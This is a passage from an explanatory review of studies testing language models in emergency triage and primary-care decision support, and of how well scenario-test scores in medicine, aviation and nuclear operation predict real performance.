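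In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models judge urgency before the record is complete. They revealed conversations between a nurse and a patient a few turns at a time and asked the models for an urgency level at five points. At all five points, every model agreed less with the answer key than it did on completed records. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, while three clinicians who judged the same conversations reached 0.887 to 0.929. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to choose a level. According to Srirag and colleagues, the models fixed on the first complaint and didn't take proper account of what the patient said later.

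This result seems to contradict the Boston study, in which the model had its largest lead when the least information was available. One likely explanation is that the Boston nurse had already finished asking questions and written a summary. The two studies also tested different tasks, diagnosis in one and judging urgency in the other. A language model wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, so the gap might be different with real patients.

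### Naming a diagnosis and managing an emergency

The grading scale in the Boston study gives full marks to any list that contains the exact diagnosis, wherever it appears. A list for the man with the peanut allergy could put asthma first and anaphylaxis fifth and still get full marks, although a doctor who treated him for asthma would not give adrenaline. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that decisions in an emergency department often concern urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, and they call their experiment a proof of concept.

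Emergency doctors also have to act on dangerous possibilities before they know the diagnosis. In a separate experiment with written cases, the researchers counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses o1-preview listed from the triage information. It typically listed 92% of them, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians did.

The researchers also included only patients whom the hospital admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. The study therefore can't show whether the model would recognise someone who could safely go home, or how well it would do with patients who needed a surgeon.

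Outside experts raised related objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey thought the press release was too optimistic in claiming that the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions", because nobody in the study made a decision about a patient in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model got wrong. The model missed the diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients at triage, and a hospital would want to know whether those were mostly minor infections or mostly heart attacks.

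### Urgency levels for 16,107 walk-in patients

Studies that replay triage decisions are much larger because hospitals record an urgency level for every patient. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for all 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German university hospital over about five months. The models received the category of complaint, the vital signs and other information from the triage desk. The answer key was the level a specialist nurse had chosen at the time on the five-level Emergency Severity Index.

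Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only one set-up, a prompt that led the model through the scale step by step, exceeded moderate agreement. Its score of 0.747 was close to the agreement other studies report between human raters. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting appears to matter more than a model's size or design. A hospital that chose a model from a published ranking could therefore get a very different result with its own prompt.

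The models' stated confidence was also too high. The researchers asked for a confidence figure with each answer and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect calibration. At an error of 0.355, answers given with 90% confidence would be right only about 55% of the time, so a nurse couldn't rely on the figure to decide which answers to check. When the researchers repeated the test, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases. Every model also did poorly at choosing between the emergency department and an urgent care practice, with a kappa of 0.30 or less.

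Models usually score higher on written test cases than on real patient records. They reached 85% in AcuityBench and 89% in the urology test, which both used written cases. On real records, the models Gaber and colleagues tested matched the recorded level for only 58% to 66% of patients. The best figure in the Greek study *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* was 61.7%.

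Model errors explain only part of that drop. The German and Greek studies used the decision of whoever was on duty as the answer key, and a colleague might have chosen another level. A model with a perfect score would have matched the staff's mistakes as well as their good decisions. The Emergency Severity Index also depends partly on how many tests and treatments staff expect the patient to need, which varies between hospitals. Real cases also include borderline patients, whom a vignette writer can leave out.

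On real records in the Greek study, every model tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors had, but the instant version of GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter of the patients the doctors admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at choosing a clinic, but it did badly at recognising patients who belonged in the shock room, which takes the most critical cases, and often sent them to internal medicine.

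Gaber and colleagues likewise found that no model was highly accurate for the most severe cases. They find it reassuring that no model confused the most critical patients with the least serious, but this result is limited because their sample had few patients at the second-lowest level of urgency and none at the lowest.

Even if a model triaged as well as experienced nurses, its advice might not help other people do the same. In *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors*, an earlier German study, doctors without triage training did not triage significantly better with a model's advice.

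### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The largest studies of live use come from clinics that provide routine rather than emergency care. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of medical training see most of the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the officer fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

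In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) gave an AI decision support tool to about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics and compared outcomes across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians checked the written records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

The researchers also express these gains as one diagnostic error avoided for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error avoided for every 13.9. Together, the figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 55% to 48%. That would be a large improvement, but nearly half of visits would still have a treatment error.

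In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, and most of the others worked for Penda.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a trial in the same network to test the tool's effect on patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, excluding anyone who needed immediate emergency stabilisation.

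Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, a missed diagnosis, and death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The table gives the adjusted odds ratios.

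| Outcome | Odds ratio with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 | Below 1 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 | Below 1 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 | Above 1 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 | Above 1 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 | Above 1 |

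In the first row, failure was slightly more common with the tool, yet the odds ratio favours it. The odds ratio is adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, and at another they saw 90 of 675. If failures were more common at clinics where officers with the tool saw most of the patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics.

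The adjusted result is still compatible with no effect. The tool could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra.

### How notes can improve when outcomes don't

The records can have improved while the failure rate stayed the same, partly because few patients had a failure to prevent. About 60% of them had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up even after a flawed plan. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, which is certainly an overestimate, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

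The officers also left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

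The third reason is that the reviewers judged the quality of care from the written record, and the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into that record. A more complete note may reflect a more careful examination or just text copied from the model. The Kenyan studies can't fully separate the two, because nobody examined the patients a second time.

### Care plans checked against the patient

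A study in Kano, Nigeria, did include a second examination. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked in two outpatient clinics, which also delivered routine care. Each of the 660 visits went through the same stages:

1. A community health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
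3. A physician at the clinic saw the same patient separately, wrote a new plan and provided the treatment.
4. Patients with relevant symptoms could have tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even if the physician hadn't ordered them.
5. The physician assessed the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

The model's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study measured its effect on plans, not on health. During the early weeks, a software fault always showed physicians the original plan first, so the researchers used physicians' assessments from only the 491 later visits.

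The health workers liked the advice and acted on it, changing the diagnosis in 41% of the plans and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans.

The checks on the patients did not support that verdict. The physicians who had examined the same people saw little or no improvement, and the laboratory results were mixed. After seeing the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

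A reviewer who sees only the health worker's note can judge whether a plan fits it, but can't know what the health worker failed to ask. If the note leaves out a symptom, a plan can fit the note and still be wrong for the patient. The model has the same limitation. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Most of the disappointing result therefore has causes other than missing information.

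The health workers in Kano were also poor at filtering out the model's mistakes, which hospitals often count on users to do. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

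These findings weaken the evidence from Kenya, where the estimates of fewer errors came from physicians reading records, but the Kenyan gains may still be real. Penda's tool flagged possible problems during the consultation, when the officer could still ask another question, while the model in Kano gave feedback on a finished plan. The staff also had different training. Still, a hospital that wants to know whether a model improves care should have someone re-examine at least some of the patients.

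### Live use in emergencies

There is much less evidence from live use in emergency departments. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (August 2026) describes an early-stage evaluation of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a major hospital. The pilot found that the system fitted safely into the department's work, but staff used it less and less over the four weeks. Four weeks is too short to rule out rare harms, and the falling use could limit how much the system helps.

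Penda had a similar difficulty with the first version of AI Consult. Clinicians had to click a button to open it and did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically. Penda also needed several attempts to get the timing right. In early tests, the advice arrived when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Late advice would be even less useful in an emergency department, where treatment may start within minutes.

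Korom and colleagues explain that Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because clinicians needed the feedback while they were still making decisions. A hospital may therefore end up using a model that scored lower on a written test because the best-scoring one is too slow.

A limited search in December 2026 found no published trial of a language model advising staff during real emergencies in ambulance dispatch, aviation, nuclear operation or disaster response. Organisations may be using such tools without publishing the results. The nearest equivalent in aviation is the Learjet experiment, which used a real aircraft but problems designed by the researchers.

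Dispatch centres could test a model on real emergencies, because they answer emergency calls every day and often record them. They could run the model alongside the dispatchers without showing anyone its advice, then compare its choices with what the ambulance crews found. A trial like this would be harder in aviation or nuclear power, where serious emergencies are so rare that it could run for years without one occurring.

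## What it takes for a test score to predict conduct in a real emergency

Two properties of a test determine how much an airline or a nuclear plant can trust a score from invented emergencies. Content validity is how well the test covers the situations and skills that matter in the real task. Predictive validity is how well its scores forecast later performance in that task.

Experts can judge content validity by comparing the scenarios with reports of real events. *AeroCopilotBench*, for example, covers handbook emergencies well but leaves out those in which the checklist is missing or fails. Even if the scenarios seem realistic, judging predictive validity requires a study that follows the same systems from the test into real events.

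### A study that would measure prediction

Such a study would go roughly like this:

1. Score a few dozen systems on the same scenarios, and keep each system unchanged from then on.
2. Observe all of them in real emergencies, including the ones that scored badly.
3. Have experts who don't know the scores judge how each system did in each event, using criteria fixed in advance.
4. Calculate how closely real performance follows the test scores.

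When the model is an adviser, the third step has to cover what the person did as well as what the model recommended. In the Oxford study, exam scores did not predict well how a model's users fared, and in Kenya, written plans improved without a clear change in patients' outcomes.

Nobody appears to have published a study like this for language models in emergencies, but researchers have tried something close to it with doctors. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues had 45 emergency physicians in Pennsylvania play an online simulation of a shift at a hospital without a trauma centre, deciding which injured patients to transfer to a trauma centre. For 38 of the physicians, the researchers could also examine records of real patients those physicians had treated over nearly four years. The records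 came mostly from before the simulation, so the study measures how well decisions in the two settings agreed more than how well the simulation predicted later decisions.

The researchers measured how well a physician tells severe injuries from minor ones separately from how readily he or she transfers a patient when unsure. A simple error rate combines the two. Across the whole group, skill at telling injuries apart in the simulation had no correlation with the same skill in practice. Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.76). Readiness to transfer showed no clear correlation in either group.

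Transfer rates in the simulation and in practice differ more than these correlations suggest. In the simulation, physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients. In practice, the typical physician saw nine such patients a year and transferred two. Some of the difference may come from the records, because the researchers worked out severity from diagnosis codes that the physician didn't have at the time. Mohan and colleagues also suspect that the simulation made transfers too easy. The mix of cases may also contribute. Half of the simulated trauma patients had severe injuries, compared with fewer than 2 in 100 of the injured patients these physicians normally saw, and anyone who expects severe injuries has good reason to transfer more readily.

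Almost all of the 12 physicians the researchers interviewed found the simulation realistic. Its content validity was therefore good by the usual standard, but the simulation still wasn't a dependable guide to practice.

A study of language models would face further difficulties. Serious emergencies are rare, and nine patients a year is many more cases than a reactor or an airliner would provide. Models also change much faster than doctors do, so by the time an airline had seen enough engine fires to judge a model, it would probably have stopped using it.

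The remaining difficulty is that operators install only the systems that score well. Suppose that test scores and real performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6 across all models. If operators install only the top quarter, the correlation among the installed models will be about 0.35, because their scores vary less. A weak correlation among installed models therefore wouldn't prove that the test had failed to screen out bad ones. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few models. With 12, as in the cockpit test, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.87.

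Running models silently alongside staff, as dispatch centres could, would get round the selection problem but wouldn't show how people respond to the advice.

### How much a perfect score rules out

An operator without a prediction study might rely on a clean record instead. If a model has never failed a test, how often could it still fail? Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

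(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

A model that passed all 73 cockpit tasks could still fail in up to about 4% of emergencies (3/73). But the tasks come from only 12 templates, and if tasks from the same template are so similar that the set amounts to 12 independent trials, that upper bound would be about 22%.

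Suppose an airline will tolerate one failure in 10,000 emergencies. To support the claim that a model fails no more often than that, it would need 3/0.0001 = 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If the model failed once, the airline would need about 47,000 trials. Running the model that many times would be easy, but each trial would have to be a different emergency, and a team of experts who wrote ten every working day would need about 12 years to write 30,000.

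The bound also applies only to emergencies drawn from the same population as the test. Suppose a model passes all 73 tasks, but only half of the emergencies in a real fleet resemble them. The test limits the failure rate to 4% in that half and sets no limit in the other half, so the overall rate could be as high as 52%. Adding more tasks of the same kind could not bring this figure below 50%, so covering more kinds of emergencies would help much more.

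### How well tests predict what doctors do

The most encouraging evidence about written cases comes from John Peabody and colleagues, who measured the same doctors' work in three ways. Trained actors, known as standardised patients, visited clinics unannounced and recorded what the doctor did. The researchers also scored the medical records of those visits and had the doctors work through written vignettes of the same cases. Each score was the share of recommended steps the doctor carried out.

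The first study, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), involved 20 physicians at two clinics for US veterans. The second involved 116 physicians at four sites, according to a 2004 release from the University of California, San Francisco, *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality*.

| How the researchers measured care | 2000 study | 2004 study |
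|---|---|---|
| Standardised patients | 76.2% | 73% |
| Vignettes | 71.0% | 68% |
| Medical records | 65.6% | 63% |

In both studies, doctors' average scores on the vignettes were within about five points of their scores with the actors, closer than the scores from their records. But group averages can be close even if the doctors who score best on vignettes aren't the ones who do best in the clinic. The cases were also routine, such as diabetes and depression. *Surveys in clinical research*, a 2026 methods paper, notes that most evidence for the validity of vignettes still comes from low-risk conditions.

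Elsewhere, vignettes have greatly overstated the quality of care. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes two studies in which healthcare providers saw an actor playing a patient with symptoms of tuberculosis and, some weeks later, a vignette of the same patient. In China, providers chose a chest X-ray or sputum test 47 percentage points more often with the vignette than with the actor. In Delhi, the difference in tuberculosis care was 62 points. Researchers call this difference the "know-do gap". The American scores averaged many small steps, while the tuberculosis studies measured whether the provider took the decisive step, which is closer to what matters in an emergency.

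Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015), in *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, tested vignettes of severe bleeding after childbirth. They turned patient files from seven French maternity units into cases that unfolded in several steps. Thirty senior obstetricians each treated four of these patients on paper. Unknown to the obstetricians, two of the four were patients they had treated themselves at least a year earlier.

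The final treatment an obstetrician chose on paper matched the real one in 49 of 60 cases (82%) when the obstetrician had treated the patient, and in 29 of 60 (48%) when a colleague had. Memory doesn't seem to explain the difference. Only one obstetrician could pick out both of their own patients when asked, and about five would have done so by guessing. The vignettes evidently captured something about how each doctor handles such bleeding in practice.

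In five cases, an obstetrician who had removed the womb immediately in real life chose to try other treatments first when answering the vignette. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that a vignette can't reproduce the urgency of a real emergency, and that doctors may give the answer they know the guidelines favour. The study also measured only whether doctors were consistent, so it doesn't show whether their decisions were right.

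### How well tests predict what pilots and reactor crews do

In a 2013 study, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The emergencies were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. All 18 pilots responded correctly when these came as they do in training. But they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, as *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports. Geven, an airline pilot, points out that standard drills give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency in different forms.

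Scoring these pilots only on the familiar versions would have given all of them full marks, without showing which ones would cope with a surprise. The sample is small, and both versions took place in a simulator, so the study can't show how large the drop would be in a real aircraft.

Nuclear safety analysts have tested the predictions of human reliability analysis (HRA) directly. For the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 crews of licensed operators faced a steam generator tube rupture and a loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil, in a full-scope simulator in Norway. Each accident had a basic and a harder version. Thirteen teams of analysts studied the scenarios and procedures and estimated how likely crews were to fail at each action, without seeing the crews' results.

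In the basic tube rupture, all 14 crews identified and closed off the leaking generator in time. In the harder version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing, and 7 of the 14 failed. Both versions required the same action, but success at the first was a poor predictor of success at the second.

Together, the analysts' predictions ranked the four hardest tube rupture actions in the right order. But their probabilities for the same action differed by up to a factor of about 100, even without the highest and lowest estimates. Some estimates were far too optimistic about the hardest actions, and no method was consistently cautious.

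In the loss-of-feedwater scenario, a score based only on timing would have passed two crews that acted in time because of a mistake. In the harder version, two of the three water level readings were wrong, so the crews never saw the condition that should have prompted them to start emergency cooling. Of the ten crews whose results the researchers could use, only three started it before the steam generators boiled dry. Two of those did so because they had mistakenly let the reactor pressure rise, which triggered a different instruction.

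All seven late crews recovered before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had been too pessimistic about recovery because they assumed that a crew that failed once was likely to fail again.

Feedback from real performance may improve such predictions. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues describe one team whose estimates were mostly a poor match for the tube rupture results. The team adjusted its approach after seeing those results, and its estimates for the loss of feedwater came very close. This is only one team, but its improvement suggests that a modest amount of data from real use could make a test of language models much more informative.

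Disaster exercises are harder to learn from, because they don't normally produce a score to compare with a later response to a real disaster. An agency that runs exercises often may also have more staff and better plans, so if it handles a flood well, the exercises may have contributed little.

### What checklist writers assume

Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, part of NASA's research on cockpit checklists, compared the emergencies that checklist writers expect with what happens in flight. It drew on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies, observation of a similar number of pilots in simulators, and checklists from more than 30 manufacturers and airlines.

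| What the writer assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The crew will recognise the problem | In simulators, crews saw low oil pressure and chose that checklist, although the engine had stopped |
| A checklist exists | In 2000, a Boeing 737's two sets of instruments disagreed about speed and height, and the captain found no checklist for it |
| The crew can find it | In 1980, a Saudi Arabian Airlines crew searched the wrong section of the manual for a cargo fire checklist, and all 301 people on board died |
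| There is time to finish it | In 1998, Swissair 111 crashed about 20 minutes after the crew noticed a smell, and the smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more |
| The crew can consult it | In 1988, part of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore off, and the crew worked through 17 checklists in 13 minutes, mostly from memory |
| The steps will work | In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines 261 completed every relevant checklist and still couldn't fix the controls |

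Burian chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they don't show how often each assumption fails. But nearly all of the assumptions are built into the cockpit test for language models, where the right procedure always works and there is no time pressure.

Real emergencies also involve several faults at once. Burian and colleagues describe a flight on which a galley fire filled the cockpit with black smoke while the electrical systems failed and the displays went dark. Radio calls and other tasks interrupt the crew, who can easily lose their place in a checklist. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft can now get into too many states for "if this, then that" checklists to cover them all.

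Warnings in real emergencies are also much less reliable than those in most tests. Between 1994 and 1999, there were 200 false cargo smoke alarms for every real one, according to research that Burian and colleagues cite. The models that explained away a lit fire warning in the simulated cockpit were wrong, but a model trained to treat every alarm as real would send many aircraft to the nearest airport unnecessarily. A test with good content validity would include false alarms and penalise a model both for dismissing real alarms and for acting on false ones.

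### Which lessons apply to a model

Stress narrows people's attention and limits how much they can hold in mind. In simulator sessions, some crews had trouble multiplying a landing distance by a figure such as 1.725. These effects don't apply to a language model, which feels no stress, but they do apply to the person who has to read or hear its advice. One crew reported difficulty talking through oxygen masks, and a voice assistant might well have trouble recognizing that speech.

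Language models probably share pilots' difficulty with unfamiliar presentations, although the cause is different. Pilots fail to recognise an emergency that doesn't look like the drill. A model may fail because the input differs from its training data, as when GPT-5.2 passed one version of the asthma case and failed another. Researchers could copy Casner's design by presenting the same electrical fire twice, once with the usual warning light and once with only a passenger's report of a burning smell, and measuring how far the success rate drops.

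A model can also lose its data, which matters most in emergencies that damage instruments. An adviser that runs on the aircraft's power would shut down when the Cessna's crew cut the electricity to fight a fire, and one on a battery-powered tablet could lose its instrument readings. False data may be worse than none. In 1996, a blocked sensor fed the wrong airspeed to a Boeing 757's autopilot, which raised the nose while the power fell too low, and the aircraft crashed. An adviser connected to that sensor would have received the same wrong airspeed. Test designers can simulate both problems by cutting off or corrupting the readings partway through a run.

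Language models have no close equivalent to the variation between human crews. The 14 reactor crews followed the same procedures in noticeably different ways, so a trap caught only half of them. A flaw in a model is likely to be present in every control room that uses the same version. But operators can also learn something about every copy by testing one, whereas a pilot's check flight covers only that pilot.

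### Why the tests are still worth running

The evidence that test scores predict conduct can be weak for people too. Mohan and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than a third of studies of medical simulations tried to meet the accepted standard for showing validity. They consider their own simulation good enough to help develop training, but not to replace assessment at work.

The strongest argument for scenario tests is that failures are much more informative than successes. Supporting a claim that a model fails no more than once in 10,000 trials takes 30,000 trials without a failure, but a single run in which the model lets air into a burning cabin proves that it can make that mistake. The developer can then look for the cause before anyone flies with the model. Tests can also expose bad procedures. The harder loss-of-feedwater scenario revealed that two faulty gauges could hide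 the signal to start emergency cooling, which is useful to a plant even if it never installs a language model.

Scenario tests also allow a fair comparison between versions, because both can face exactly the same emergencies. Real events can't offer this, since the new version might simply have an easier month. Imagine that a new version passes 15 cockpit tasks that the old one failed, fails 4 that the old one passed, and does the same on the other 54. If the versions were equally good and the tasks independent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. (Variants of the same emergency aren't fully independent, so the real evidence would be somewhat weaker.)

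An operator still shouldn't install the new version based on that total. The four new failures might all be engine fires that the old version handled reliably, and crews who had learned to trust the adviser on engine fires would have no warning that it had changed.
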